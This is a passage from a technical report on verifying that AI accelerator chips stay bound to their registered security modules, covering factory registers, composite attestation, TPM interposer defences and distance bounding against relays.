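The guide by Diamond and colleagues, SP 1800-34 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a prototype that combined these schemes with laptops from HP Inc., a server from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and hard drives from Seagate. None of the tested products was an AI accelerator. The table shows how the prototype identified the parts of each machine.

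| Equipment | Parts with an identity key | Parts identified by readable details |
|---|---|---|
| Dell server | The iDRAC, which the tool challenges, and the TPM, whose certificate number the tool compares | The other parts in the inventory |
| Computers in Intel's scheme | The TPM, whose key's serial number the tool compares | Motherboard, processors, memory and internal drives |
| HPE server | The TPM, with identity keys installed at the factory | The other parts in the hardware list |
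| Dell and HP Inc. laptops | The TPM | Motherboard, chassis and other listed parts |
| Seagate drives | The drive itself, which signs a challenge | None needed to identify the drive |

Diamond and colleagues tested whether the tools would detect a wrong part. They gave Intel's tool the component file and then a platform certificate from a different computer, and both checks failed, as they should. They also changed a virtual machine's simulated hardware, and the monitoring system detected the change.

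In all these tests, the machine reported its components accurately and the report differed from the record. A transplant with a good decoy changes the hardware but not the report. The researchers state that their evaluation was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, so it provides little evidence about what a determined owner could do.

The Seagate drives are the best precedent for accelerators. Each drive has its own private key and a certificate from Seagate. The checking tool sends a challenge and verifies the drive's signature on it, so a decoy would need the drive's private key as well as its serial number. However, the challenge in the identity check is a timestamp. If the drive will sign any timestamp, an owner could collect signatures for future dates and then remove the drive. A separate check of the drive's firmware uses 16 random bytes, which the owner could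 not predict.

### Who signs

NVIDIA's certificates for the TPMs in its switch trays show how a company can distribute signing authority among factories. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a chain with four levels:

1. A root authority certifies NVIDIA's other authorities.
2. An authority for TPM identities, held at NVIDIA's headquarters, certifies the provisioning facilities.
3. An authority at a provisioning facility certifies the devices made there.
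4. The attestation key in each TPM signs reports.

External roots of trust also have certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root, and NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out certificates from anyone else.

An authority at each site lets a factory keep working when its connection to headquarters fails. If someone misuses one site's signing key, NVIDIA can revoke that site's authority without affecting the others. But the revocation would also invalidate the site's legitimate records, so the manufacturer needs a central copy showing when each record arrived.

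These certificates authenticate keys, and NVIDIA's description includes no field for a paired die. The factory could add one using an existing signing system, but it would have to authenticate the die's identity before signing. Otherwise the field would be only as reliable as a serial-number label.

Intel's central signing reduces the amount of secure equipment each factory needs. However, Intel's signature shows only that Intel received the data from the supplier, so if the factory sends the wrong serial number, Intel will sign it.

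### Trusting the first pairing seen

The verifier could do without factory records by accepting the first pair it sees and rejecting any later change. This approach is called trust on first use. The remote-login program SSH typically uses it, storing a server's public key at the first connection and warning the user if the key later changes. The NIST prototype also let buyers record a computer's components themselves as a baseline. In the first phase, the laboratory created its own certificates for the Dell and HP Inc. laptops. Buyers can generate platform certificates with free software from the US National Security Agency (NSA). NSA's *Which Spec Version?* recommends version 2.1 for new work.

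Trust on first use works if no attacker interferes with the first contact. In export control, the first contact may happen after the suspected smuggler has received the hardware. If the verifier identifies dies by serial number, the recipient can present a decoy from the start. The verifier will then register the decoy and raise an alarm only if someone replaces it with the real accelerator.

The method is more useful when each die has a certified key. Suppose a manufacturer ships 100 accelerators and ten disappear on the way, but the buyer still has all 100 key holders. At the first check, the buyer can present only 90 dies. If the register doesn't allow the same die to be paired twice, ten key holders remain unpaired.

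The verifier then knows that ten accelerators are missing, if it knew how many to expect. The buyer could still substitute genuine dies from elsewhere, perhaps from broken accelerators whose security processors still work. A factory record would prevent this because it specifies which die belongs with each key holder.

Trust on first use therefore makes most sense for boards that have no factory record, preferably with an inspector present at the first check. The inspector then replaces the factory as the trusted party, but still needs a way to tell a real accelerator from a replica.

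### False records and missing records

An accelerator may pass through several companies, possibly in different countries, before it reaches a customer. One makes the die, another packages it, a third assembles the board and a fourth installs the board in a server. If the key holder is on the accelerator board, the board assembler can record the pairing. If the key holder is a TPM or BMC on the server's main board, the pair does not exist until someone installs the accelerator, so the server maker has to record it. That record becomes outdated whenever a technician moves the accelerator to another server.

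A dishonest employee could create a record that pairs a genuine key holder with a decoy. All later checks would then accept the decoy. NCC Group did not examine this risk in Dell's scheme, because attacks on the factory's systems were outside the scope of its review.

The manufacturer can limit what one employee can do by splitting the work. The die's maker gives each die an identity when it passes its final test, and the register accepts only identities on the maker's list. A board assembler could still pair the wrong parts, but could not register a made-up die. The list must exclude rejected dies, because a rejected die with a working security processor could serve as a decoy. The register should also refuse a second pairing for the same die and require both chips to sign the request for a record. Dell's scheme already requires the server's own hardware to sign the certificate request.

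Clerical errors are individually less serious but probably more common. If 0.1% of one million records contained a mistake, 1,000 honest buyers would appear to have swapped their accelerators. A second live check before shipping, like Dell's, should catch most of these errors. If it caught 99%, ten false accusations would remain, and the manufacturer would need a way to correct them that smugglers couldn't exploit by also claiming a clerical error.

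Boards built before a manufacturer's scheme started have no signed record. Intel introduced its scheme in 2018, so older Intel computers would normally lack one. The manufacturer may be able to create a record later if the factory's test logs contain both identities. A sample statement published by Intel gives a manufacturing date of October 2018 and a signing date of May 2020, so signing does not have to happen on the assembly line. But a late record can be no more reliable than the logs it is based on, and factories probably did not log a key holder's public key if they had no reason to.

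### What a register would cost

Reading both identities, signing the record and repeating the check might take ten seconds per board. For one million accelerators a year, that is about 2,800 hours, or 23 days on five stations running around the clock.

The fixed costs matter more. If the manufacturer has six assembly sites, each with two hardware security modules at $25,000 apiece, the modules would cost $60,000 a year spread over five years. Secure rooms and staff, at $250,000 per site, might add $1.5 million a year. Another $1 million might pay for the people who run the register, answer verifiers, correct mistakes and withdraw old records. The total is about $2.6 million a year, or $2.60 per accelerator. Installing shared secrets requires similar equipment, so some of these costs would overlap.

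A company that makes only 10,000 boards a year at one site would pay about $126 per board on the same assumptions, mostly for the register. It would do better to share a central service like Intel's. Storage costs almost nothing for either company, since one million 2-kilobyte records occupy 2 gigabytes.

Registering accelerators already in use requires people to visit them. If 100,000 GPUs sit in servers of eight and an inspector needs ten minutes per server, the work takes about 2,100 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs roughly $3 per GPU, excluding travel. Inspectors would also need the owners' permission to enter or a law that gives them access.

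## Attestation that covers both parts

The verifier can use a register of correct pairs to look up which die belongs with which key holder, but it still needs live evidence from both chips. Separate reports are not enough, because the owner's software can send the same nonce to a TPM in one server and a processor in another, as in the mix-and-match attack. Both reports will be genuine, and neither signature will contain anything about the other chip.

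If the register pairs TPM 1 with processor 1, the verifier can reject a report from processor 2, but the pairing does not show that the two chips have been communicating with each other. Processor 1 could start modified firmware while the owner sends TPM 1 approved measurements in place of the true ones. The verifier would then receive genuine reports from both of the right chips and wrongly conclude that processor 1 had started approved firmware.

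### Composite evidence

In composite evidence, each part signs a statement that identifies the other, and both statements contain the same nonce. Let *sk_K* and *pk_K* be the key holder's private and public keys, and *sk_D* and *pk_D* the die's. With *m_K* and *m_D* for their measurements, the two signatures are:

σ_K = Sign(sk_K, n ‖ m_K ‖ H(pk_D))

σ_D = Sign(sk_D, n ‖ m_D ‖ H(pk_K))

The verifier accepts only if both signatures are valid for *n*, each contains the hash of the other chip's public key, and the register lists the two keys as a pair. A key holder beside a decoy fails this test because the decoy cannot produce σ_D.

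The hashes are useful only if each chip has authenticated the other. If software on the server gives the key holder a public key to include, an attacker can supply any key. The two chips should therefore first open an authenticated session in which each proves that it has its private key. Each then signs the key it verified in that session, and the die sends its measurements through the same session.

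All this requires the die to have its own identity key. The usual reason for still giving the accelerator a separate key holder is that servers already contain TPMs, and a TPM offers storage and rules for using keys that a small security block on the die may lack.

### How a processor and its TPM identify each other

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes a design of this kind in detail. The draft is dated 28 May and was open for public comment from 4 June to 3 August. The group's document library now lists the guidance as a reference document, last updated on 10 November, so a final version appears to be out and may differ in places from the draft.

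The draft guidance covers interposers between a processor and its TPM. Data-centre hardware is exposed to them because designers often spread it over several modules. The draft assumes an attacker who can read, drop, change or redirect TPM commands, steal the TPM and send it new commands, and make the processor start the attacker's firmware. It also assumes that someone with physical access can get past an external root of trust.

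On the processor's side, the design relies on an integrated root of trust with a DICE Protection Environment (DPE). In ordinary DICE, each layer of software receives a private key and has to protect it. That is hard on a large processor with many start-up stages, so the DPE keeps the keys and signs on the software's behalf. When the TPM supports SPDM, a start-up runs as follows:

1. The integrated root of trust derives a key from its built-in secret and its own firmware. A certificate chain links this key to the processor's manufacturer.
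2. The root of trust measures the platform firmware, which runs on the main processor, and the DPE updates the key accordingly.
3. The platform firmware reads the TPM's public key and sends a hash of it to the DPE. The DPE changes the processor's key again and records the hash in the new key's certificate.
4. The platform firmware opens an encrypted SPDM session with the TPM. The DPE signs for the processor with the new key.
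5. The firmware creates a marker in the TPM that disappears if the TPM resets. Creating it requires the processor's current key.
6. The firmware closes the session, and the DPE changes the key once more by mixing in a constant. The firmware opens a new session with the resulting key.
7. Later software either takes over this session or opens its own, after checking that the TPM still has the same key.

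In simplified form, the processor's key changes like this:

k_0 = KDF(U, f_0)

k_1 = KDF(k_0, f_1)

k_2 = KDF(k_1, H(pk_T))

k_3 = KDF(k_2, c)

Here *U* is the secret built into the processor, *f_0* and *f_1* are the hashes of the two pieces of firmware, *pk_T* is the TPM's public key and *c* is the constant. The same processor, firmware and TPM produce the same *k_3* at every start, and changing any of the three produces a different key.

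The platform firmware only has to record which TPM it found, not determine whether it is the right one. The verifier can later read the pairing from the certificate.

The draft also includes a stopgap procedure for TPMs without SPDM. The platform firmware records the TPM's endorsement key or attestation key in the DPE, then encrypts a random value so that only that TPM can recover it. The firmware and the TPM both derive session keys from this value. The firmware loads the processor's public key into the TPM and sets a rule that using the protected resources requires a signature from the matching private key. The TPM's reply includes a MAC, which shows the firmware that the intended TPM executed the command unchanged. The later steps are much the same as with SPDM.

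### Redirecting measurements to another TPM

An attacker can use a spare TPM to hide a modified bootloader. While the platform firmware measures the bootloader, the attacker sends the true measurement to the spare TPM and an approved one to the legitimate TPM. The attacker then reconnects the legitimate TPM before the bootloader runs. The firmware detects no error because every command it sent received a proper reply.

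Step 3 exposes this attack. The firmware has recorded the spare TPM's key, so the processor's certificate identifies the wrong TPM. The processor also gets a different key, so it cannot use anything that the legitimate TPM reserves for its usual key.

An attacker can also wait until the platform firmware has recorded the legitimate TPM, then switch to the spare just before the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The certificate then identifies the right TPM even though the spare received the kernel's true measurement. The Trusted Computing Group calls this second-stage redirection. The group's defence is for each stage of software to pass the TPM's key to the next, which compares it with the key of the TPM now responding. If the keys differ, the bootloader instructs the DPE to stop signing until the next restart. This defence relies on the bootloader being trustworthy, which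 the verifier can confirm from measurements inside the processor.

The attacker could also reset the TPM without restarting the processor, then fill the TPM's empty registers with approved measurements. But the reset erases the marker from step 5, and later software cannot recreate it because the DPE has moved from *k_2* to *k_3*.

The draft's preferred approach is still to store measurements in the integrated root of trust, so that they never cross the wires. If some have to go to the TPM, the processor should send them through the session and prove to the verifier that it did. Either way, the DPE must hold measurements of all the firmware needed to communicate with the TPM.

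If the software finds a TPM command missing or altered, it ends the session and disables the processor's key until the next restart. An electrical fault on the bus could presumably trigger the same response as deliberate interference, leaving an honest owner's accelerator unable to attest in the middle of a long job.

### Why a fixed secret was not enough

The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) took a simpler approach, in which each computer has a fixed "Host Secret". The aim was to stop someone from moving a TPM to another computer and recovering the data it protects. At every start, the early firmware derives a value *s* from the secret and sends it, encrypted, to a special register in the TPM. The register starts empty and can only accumulate values:

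v = H(0 ‖ s)

The TPM releases the protected data only when the register contains *v*. Anyone may read *v*, but only someone who knows *s* can make the TPM compute it. The data stay locked if someone moves the TPM to another computer.

This would not stop a transplanted TPM from producing attestations for a decoy, because the condition applies to stored data, not attestation. A designer could put the same condition on a signing key, but the secret would also have to be in the compute die. The 2023 guidance allows it to be in another component, which the owner could leave with the TPM.

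The 2023 design assumes that only trusted software can access the Host Secret. The 2026 draft drops this assumption because an attacker at the board can also control the wires that deliver firmware to the processor. The attacker can supply altered firmware, or an old approved version with a known bug, and use it to misuse the secret. Even a hardware block that never releases the secret would answer challenges for the altered firmware. With DICE, altering the firmware changes *f_1* and all the keys that follow, so the altered firmware never obtains the approved version's key.

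A fixed secret does have a speed advantage, because the 2023 guidance uses it to open sessions without public-key arithmetic.

### What the verifier has to check

The 2026 draft lets the TPM restrict a signing key so that it works only for one processor running particular firmware. The TPM stores this restriction as a rule containing the processor's public key. To check the pair, the verifier needs four pieces of evidence:

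| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The TPM's signed description of the signing key, including its rule | This TPM holds the key and reserves it for a particular processor key |
| The processor's certificate chain | Which processor and firmware have that processor key, and which TPM they found at start-up |
| The platform certificate and the TPM's endorsement certificate | The manufacturer put these two parts in the same machine |
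| A signature on *n* from the restricted key | The processor can use the key now |

The first three could be recordings, so the check relies on the fourth to show that the response is current. A TPM left beside a decoy will not produce that signature, because the decoy cannot open a session with the right processor key. This meets the definition of binding, with the TPM as the key holder that withholds the signature.

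However, the TPM will create a restricted key for any processor. If the owner connects a different processor, it can open its own session and obtain its own signing key. All the signatures will be valid and the two chips will correctly identify each other, so only the manufacturer's record shows that they are the wrong pair. The draft deliberately has no pairing step and leaves the verifier to decide whether the pair is acceptable. A verifier that accepts an ordinary, unrestricted TPM attestation key gets no protection.

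The Trusted Computing Group's draft excludes several attacks that matter more when the owner is the adversary. It does not cover opening either chip's package, or stealing *U*, the secret built into the processor, or the seeds from which the TPM derives its keys. Someone who extracted *U* could compute the processor's key for any firmware and build a perfect decoy. The draft also excludes unknown bugs in approved firmware, interception between the processors of a multi-processor server, and reading secrets from the processor's memory.

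That last exclusion matters because software may keep the session keys in memory. An owner who copied the keys could remove the processor and have a decoy continue the session, at least until the TPM reset. To prevent this, the verifier could have the DPE sign *n* as well, since the DPE does not release its keys to software. The verifier would still need a separate proximity check to detect a processor that answers over a network.

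The draft concerns server processors and BMCs, so it needs adapting for accelerators. If the server's main processor opens the session with the TPM, the evidence binds that processor, and the owner can still remove the accelerator. Either the compute die has to take the processor's role, or the main processor has to authenticate the accelerator and include the accelerator's public key in the composite evidence. The second option creates a chain of two pairings, and the register has to contain both.

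### The BMC as a go-between

A remote verifier often reaches the security chips on a board only through the BMC. How much a dishonest owner can gain by moving or compromising the BMC depends on what the verifier lets the BMC do.

| The BMC's role | After relocation, with its firmware intact | After a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Vouches for the hardware on its own word | Reports whatever answers on its wires, including a decoy that repeats a serial number | Can invent the whole inventory |
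| Forwards reports that each component signed | Can deliver fresh reports only from chips it can still reach | Can withhold reports or fetch genuine ones from other machines, but cannot forge them |
| Countersigns the collected reports | Countersigns only for chips it can still reach | Can countersign genuine reports from other machines |

Dell's iDRAC is close to the first case for most components.

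NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray is an example of forwarding. The verifier logs in to the BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, and requests a list of attesting components. It then selects one and supplies a nonce. The BMC obtains the signed measurements from that component's external root of trust over SPDM, and the verifier downloads them. According to NVIDIA, the verifier deals only with the BMC and cannot see the exchange inside the tray.

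The signature protects the measurements in transit, but it doesn't cover the link between each root of trust and the component it protects. The BMC reports that link separately, in its Redfish entry for each root of trust, so the verifier has to trust the BMC to report it correctly.

NVIDIA publishes a single set of reference measurements for the tray's two switch chips because they normally run the same firmware. If a compromised BMC answered a request about one switch with a report from the other's root of trust, the measurements would still match. The verifier would detect the substitution only if it had recorded which certificate belongs to which root of trust.

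When an external root of trust signs a firmware image, the signature does not identify the die running that image, because thousands of dies may run the same one. To make the evidence composite, the die would have to sign a statement identifying the root of trust. A Hopper GPU with an external root of trust has one signing key in the die and another in the root of trust, so future firmware might be able to link their two reports if the hardware allows it.

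The nonce must also come from the verifier. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, which covers network cards with their own processors, requires the client to generate a nonce for every request. The nonce is optional in HPE's server interface and in NVIDIA's command-line tool for the switch tray.

The switch tray's TPM reports come through network ports connected to the tray's main processor and are not available from the BMC. NVIDIA's documentation describes no field in either kind of report that identifies the other signer. A verifier can use the same nonce for both, but that does not prove the reports came from the same tray.

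A BMC could connect the reports by countersigning them. If it collects reports *r_1* to *r_j* and has the private key *sk_B*, it computes:

β = Sign(sk_B, n ‖ H(r_1 ‖ … ‖ r_j))

The BMC's countersignature prevents anyone from adding or replacing a report afterward. It also ties the reports to any location measurement that the BMC signs with the same nonce. But it proves that the components were on the BMC's board only if the BMC's firmware behaves correctly and its wires connect to the right components. The verifier therefore needs a trustworthy measurement of the BMC's firmware, preferably from a root of trust inside the BMC's chip.

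The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, provides general terms for this arrangement in RFC 9334, its 2023 architecture for remote attestation. A "composite device" has several parts that each produce evidence, and a "lead attester" collects the evidence and passes it to the verifier. In the RFC's example, a large network router, the main module reports on the layout of the whole device and the other modules report on themselves. A transplant changes the layout, and the verifier depends on the lead attester to report it.

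### Two research designs

*SGXIO* addresses the pairing of one TPM with one processor. It protects what people type and see on their own computers from a compromised operating system. A small trusted program called a hypervisor controls the keyboard and screen, and an SGX enclave uses the TPM's report to check that the computer started the right hypervisor. Without further protection, a cuckoo attack could hide a modified hypervisor from this check.

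To prevent this, the system integrator supplies the TPM's public key, and the enclave stores a copy encrypted with a key available only on that processor, so an enclave on another processor cannot decrypt it. Whenever the enclave restarts, it decrypts the copy and accepts reports only from the matching TPM. The enclave's code could also contain a list of approved integrators, so that an attacker cannot register a different TPM.

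The pairing works in only one direction, because the enclave can identify its TPM but the TPM will sign for any computer. To detect a transplant, a remote verifier would therefore have to get the enclave's result instead of accepting the TPM's report directly. The enclave also cannot determine whether the trusted hypervisor started it or an attacker started a copy on the same processor. *SGXIO* addresses this by having the hypervisor hide the TPM from the ordinary operating system. The design excludes physical attacks because it is meant to protect the person at the keyboard, so it would need a new security analysis before anyone used it against a hostile owner.

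Rezabek and colleagues designed Proof of Cloud for customers who want to know that a confidential virtual machine is running in a reputable data centre. The processor signs a report about the virtual machine, and a TPM certified by the cloud provider identifies the server. When the customer rents a whole server and does not trust its software, the evidence is linked as follows:

1. At start-up, an Intel feature called TXT records measurements of the server's hypervisor and virtual TPM in two registers of the physical TPM. A virtual TPM is a program that provides TPM functions to a virtual machine.
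2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while these registers contain approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new public key.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key into the report that the processor's attestation system signs.
4. The verifier checks the nonce in both reports, the hash of the key and the certificate chains, then compares the measurements that the two reports have in common.

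Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and report that it adds little delay. They proved that it provides the intended location guarantee against an attacker who controls the server's software. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the cloud provider certifies its TPMs honestly.

The comparison in step 4 cannot identify a machine because, as Rezabek and colleagues point out, machines with identical software produce identical measurements. The link therefore depends mainly on the key hash in step 3. That hash exposes a later switch to another virtual TPM, but it may not expose an attacker who connects the virtual machine to a remote virtual TPM from the beginning, because the virtual machine would then record the remote key. Intel's report also contains a unique hardware identifier, so the provider could remove this doubt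 by publishing which processor belongs with which TPM.

The most useful idea in Proof of Cloud for accelerators is to put the key holder's public key in a field that the die's report already has. Many attestation reports have a free field, normally used for the nonce, which could instead hold a single hash of both the nonce and the key. This change may require only new firmware. The design would need stronger protection against a hostile owner than Proof of Cloud assumes, and the die would still have to authenticate the key holder before including its key.

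### What composite evidence would cost

The hardware is cheap if it is part of the original chip design. If a wafer costs $18,000 and holds 60 dies of 800 square millimetres, each die costs $300, and an integrated root of trust taking up 1 square millimetre accounts for about 40 cents of that. Designing and testing it might cost $20 million, or $10 per accelerator over a production run of two million. GPUs like the H100 already have on-die security processors and an identity key, so much of the remaining work would be on firmware.

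The preferred version of the design needs a TPM that supports SPDM. wolfSSL's *Hardware-Backed Security Using wolfTPM with SPDM* lists two suitable models, from Nuvoton and NSING. The standard for carrying TPM commands over SPDM is still in development, and the Trusted Computing Group is accepting comments on version 2.0 until 20 December 2026.

Start-up would probably take less than a second longer. On the Infineon TPM that Fenner measured for Linux, opening a protected session and recording one measurement took 108 milliseconds. At that speed, four sessions would add about 0.4 seconds. Unlike Linux, this design can reuse one session for many measurements. The Trusted Computing Group did not consider start-up time when designing the procedure, but half a second makes little difference to a server that takes minutes to start.

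The verifier's computing load is also small. If one check involves 12 signatures and each takes a millisecond to verify, checking 100,000 accelerators once a day would take one processor core 20 minutes.

Firmware updates create more work because each one changes the processor's key, so the TPM's restricted signing key stops working. The Trusted Computing Group's design explicitly excludes transferring such keys. After each update, the TPM has to create a new signing key, and the verifier has to confirm that the new key's rule identifies the same die with approved firmware. Four updates a year on 100,000 accelerators would mean 400,000 new keys. Software could handle nearly all of them, because the processor's certificate chain still leads to the same die. If 0.1% went wrong, staff would have to investigate 400 cases a year. Four engineers at $250,000 each could maintain the software and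 the lists of approved firmware for $1 million a year, or $10 per accelerator.

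## Checking that the two parts are close together

Composite evidence identifies both chips and ties them to one nonce, but it contains no information about the distance between them. This makes the distant-die attack possible. For example, the key holder could stay at its registered site in Singapore while an adapter on the old board forwards its messages to the accelerator in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away, and every tag and signature would still be valid.

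More cryptography does not help detect that the die is far away. The processor-specific key of Sasaki and colleagues reveals when messages are relayed to a different machine, but here the reply comes from the correct die.

Timing the key holder's replies from outside shows only where the key holder is, unless it must fetch a tag from the die before replying. If the die is in Shenzhen, fetching the tag adds at least 17 milliseconds to the reply, or 26 over optical fibre. The verifier can detect this delay only if the chips' normal response time varies by much less than that.

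### How distance bounding works

Distance bounding sets an upper limit on a device's distance by timing its reply to a challenge. A signal covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 km in fibre. A secure limit has to assume the vacuum speed, because a radio link through air is almost as fast. Since the signal travels both ways, a millisecond of delay allows a distance of up to 150 km, a microsecond 150 metres and a nanosecond 15 centimetres.

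*Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) traces the method to Brands and Chaum, who proposed it in 1994 against relay attacks. Thieves now use such attacks on contactless payment cards and wireless car keys. If the other device needs a time *t* to process a challenge and may be at most a distance *d* away, the reply has to arrive within:

T = t + 2d/c

where *c* is the speed of light. On an accelerator board, the travel time is a few nanoseconds, so nearly all of *T* is processing time. The limit has to allow for the die's slowest honest reply, t_slow. A distant die that replies in its fastest time, t_fast, can use the difference for travel, which allows a distance of:

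x = c(t_slow − t_fast)/2

A long processing time is therefore acceptable if it is steady and the owner cannot shorten it.

It is safer to time an operation that involves almost no calculation. Hancke and Kuhn designed a protocol of this kind for two devices with a shared secret. On an accelerator board it would work as follows:

1. The key holder and the die exchange nonces and use their secret *S* to compute two strings of 128 random-looking bits, *A* and *B*.
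2. The key holder starts a timer and sends a random bit.
3. The die returns the next bit of *A* if it received a 0, or the next bit of *B* if it received a 1.
4. The key holder stops the timer and repeats steps 2 and 3 for the remaining positions.
5. The key holder accepts if every answer is correct and arrived in time.

The smuggler's adapter cannot wait for answers from Shenzhen, but it can send the die guessed challenges in advance. Half the guesses will be right, which gives the adapter the correct answer. For the other half it has to guess the answer, and will be right half the time. Its chance of success is 3/4 per round, and for the whole exchange:

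(3/4)^128 ≈ 1 in 10^16

The calculation assumes that the die answers only once for each position. The die also has to keep both strings in hardware that its firmware cannot read, because compromised firmware could otherwise send them to the adapter beforehand.

### Signatures are slow and uneven

Parno considered distance bounding for TPMs in 2008 and rejected it. A TPM took half a second or more to identify itself, long enough for light to circle the earth almost four times. The time also varied considerably, both on a single TPM and between brands. A variation of only 10%, or 50 milliseconds, would hide the round trip to a TPM 7,500 km away.

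Later chips are faster, but their timing still depends on the computer they are attached to. Chakraborty and colleagues found that an Infineon TPM took 21 milliseconds to produce a 64-bit random number in a laptop, while the same model took 63 milliseconds when attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer.

Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues had a laptop's TPM 2.0 chip sign two timestamps during a card payment (*Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*). This added about 16 milliseconds, or 8 per signature. The standard deviation of the payment reader's processing time rose from 0.9 to 3.8 milliseconds. In 3.8 milliseconds, a signal could travel 570 km and back.

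Uneven signing times can also expose the key. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) recorded up to 40,000 signing times per test on TPMs from several manufacturers and recovered private keys from the timing differences in Intel's and STMicroelectronics' products. A verifier should not rely on timing a signature unless the chip takes the same time whatever the key.

### Fink's experiment with a remote TPM

Fink and colleagues tried to overcome the variation by timing many TPM replies together. In their scenario, the impostor computer takes the place of a public kiosk, such as a voting terminal. The user carries a smart card, which checks the kiosk like this:

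1. The card sends a nonce, and the TPM returns a signed reading of its internal clock.
2. The card requests a signed report with a fresh nonce, waits for the answer and repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. The TPM signs another clock reading.
4. The card checks the reports and compares the elapsed time with earlier measurements from a kiosk known to be genuine.

The TPM can time this exchange even though its own location is in doubt, because it follows the protocol and cannot start on the next nonce until its previous answer has reached the card.

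The researchers tested the two halves of the path separately. For one half, they timed several hundred runs of 200 requests to an STMicroelectronics TPM in a Dell desktop. Each run took about 148.8 seconds, or 0.74 seconds per request. For the other, they timed 1,600 runs of 200 messages to SIM cards. The combined standard deviation was 0.5 milliseconds per run, so they set a limit of 0.82 milliseconds above the expected time, at 95% confidence. To forward the 1.5 megabytes of traffic within that margin, an attacker would need a connection of 14.8 gigabits per second.

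That result is optimistic because the researchers never ran a relay and calculated the standard deviation from only the largest cluster of results. The TPM runs fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, probably because the operating system interrupted them, and the smart-card runs fell into clusters about 0.6 seconds apart. An honest run in a later cluster would exceed the limit. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are likely but did not measure how often they occur. Even without the clusters, a 95% limit would reject 5% of honest runs, or 5,000 a day if a verifier checked 100,000 accelerators daily.

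An export authority could use a much looser limit. The relay to Shenzhen would delay each of the 200 replies by at least 17 milliseconds, adding about 3.5 seconds to the run. This is several times the gap between the smart-card clusters, so Parno's objection may be too strong for long distances. But 3.5 seconds is only 2.3% of the run, and the owner could hide the delay by making the TPM sign that much faster. It is hard to say how difficult that would be, because the data come from only one TPM. In a doctoral thesis on trusted hardware, Puddu considers TPMs too slow for any practical distance bounding.

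### Timing a simple reply instead

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) moves the slow cryptography outside the timed part. It attaches a trusted USB device to a computer with an SGX processor. The device and an enclave open an encrypted session, then the device sends a random number *r* and the enclave returns *r* + 1.

Puddu reports about 20 million test rounds, some normal and some with a simulated relay. Normal replies took 185 microseconds on average, and 95% took between 150 and 200. For the relay, the researchers connected a second computer through a one-metre network cable and gave it the answers in advance. They also halved the measured network delays to allow for better equipment. The relayed replies still took 264 microseconds on average.

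The device accepts the computer if at least 15 of 50 replies arrive within 186 microseconds. Puddu calculates that an honest computer passes with probability 0.999999977, and the simulated relay with probability 3.55 × 10^−34. If 100,000 machines were checked daily, there would be one false alarm about every 14 months. The device then continues checking at 83 rounds a second, so that nobody can move the device to another computer and keep the session open.

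The relay's tiny chance of success applies only to the link the researchers simulated. They assumed an attacker without physical access to the target computer. Puddu concedes that the prototype could fail to detect a relay to a neighbouring server over InfiniBand, a data-centre network with delays as low as 7 microseconds. A hostile owner could install even faster equipment.

But no equipment can send a signal faster than light. Even if all processing were instantaneous, a reply within 186 microseconds could come from at most 28 km away. This limit is too coarse to identify a rack, but more than precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. Chakraborty and colleagues' SIM-card design also looks stronger by this reasoning, because a relay that met its limit of 721 microseconds could span at most 108 km.

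### Identifying the device in front of an inspector

Other researchers have tried to establish which device contains a security chip when a person can stand beside the device. Zhang and colleagues call this presence attestation, and Sethi and colleagues describe its two stages. "Existence checking" shows that genuine security hardware is responding, and "residence checking" shows that the hardware is inside the device at hand.

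De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, review three versions of the residence check:

| Version | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The security hardware reports its GPS position, and the user compares it with a map | A device nearby gives the same position, and attackers can fake GPS signals |
| Scene | The user chooses a scene, and the hardware reports a photograph of it | An attacker can show the scene to another device on a screen |
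| Sight | The verifier and the device exchange messages through screens and cameras, and the verifier times them | The result depends on camera speed and careful positioning |

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues then define a more general problem. A verifier selects a physical device, and some root of trust supplies a public key. A protocol is complete if it almost always accepts a key that the selected device's root of trust generated. It is secure if it has only a negligible chance of accepting any other key. The verifier and the root of trust are both honest, but that doesn't solve the problem because the root of trust cannot determine which device it is in.

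Their solution uses a fingerprint as part of the challenge:

1. A person touches a sensor on the verifier's device, which uses the fingerprint to lock a random number.
2. The verifier sends the locked number to the root of trust that supplied the key.
3. The same person touches the fingerprint sensor on the selected device.
4. The root of trust inside that device receives the fingerprint, unlocks the number and signs it.

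Malware can forward the locked number to a distant device, but the person's finger is not there to unlock it. If the verifier is elsewhere, someone can bring a previously identified device to the site and use its sensor in step 1.

This works better for a phone with malware than for an accelerator with a hostile owner. The researchers exclude hardware attacks, including changes to the wiring between the sensor and the root of trust. They also assume nobody has a copy of the fingerprint. Accelerators have no fingerprint sensors, and if a manufacturer added one to the board, the owner could forward its signals along with the key holder's.

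De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues reject distance bounding for their own problem because it shows that some device is nearby, not which one. They add that signing times vary by more than the few nanoseconds of error the method can tolerate. Neither objection rules out distance bounding for accelerators, because the binding already identifies the die and an export authority can tolerate errors of many kilometres.

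### Who measures the time

Mastercard's protection against relays relies on the shop's payment reader to time the card. Boureanu and colleagues point out that a dishonest reader can ignore the result, because the bank receives no proof of the check. In one of their designs, a TPM in the reader signs the time twice, once before the reader sends its challenge and once after the card replies. The challenge includes part of the first signature, so the reader cannot send it before the first time is signed. The bank then calculates the delay from the two signed times.

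In tests, this design stopped relayed payments even when the reader was dishonest. It works well against relays that add more than 10 milliseconds but not against those that add less than 5. A delay of 10 milliseconds corresponds to 1,000 km of fibre, so the same precision would detect the relay to Shenzhen.

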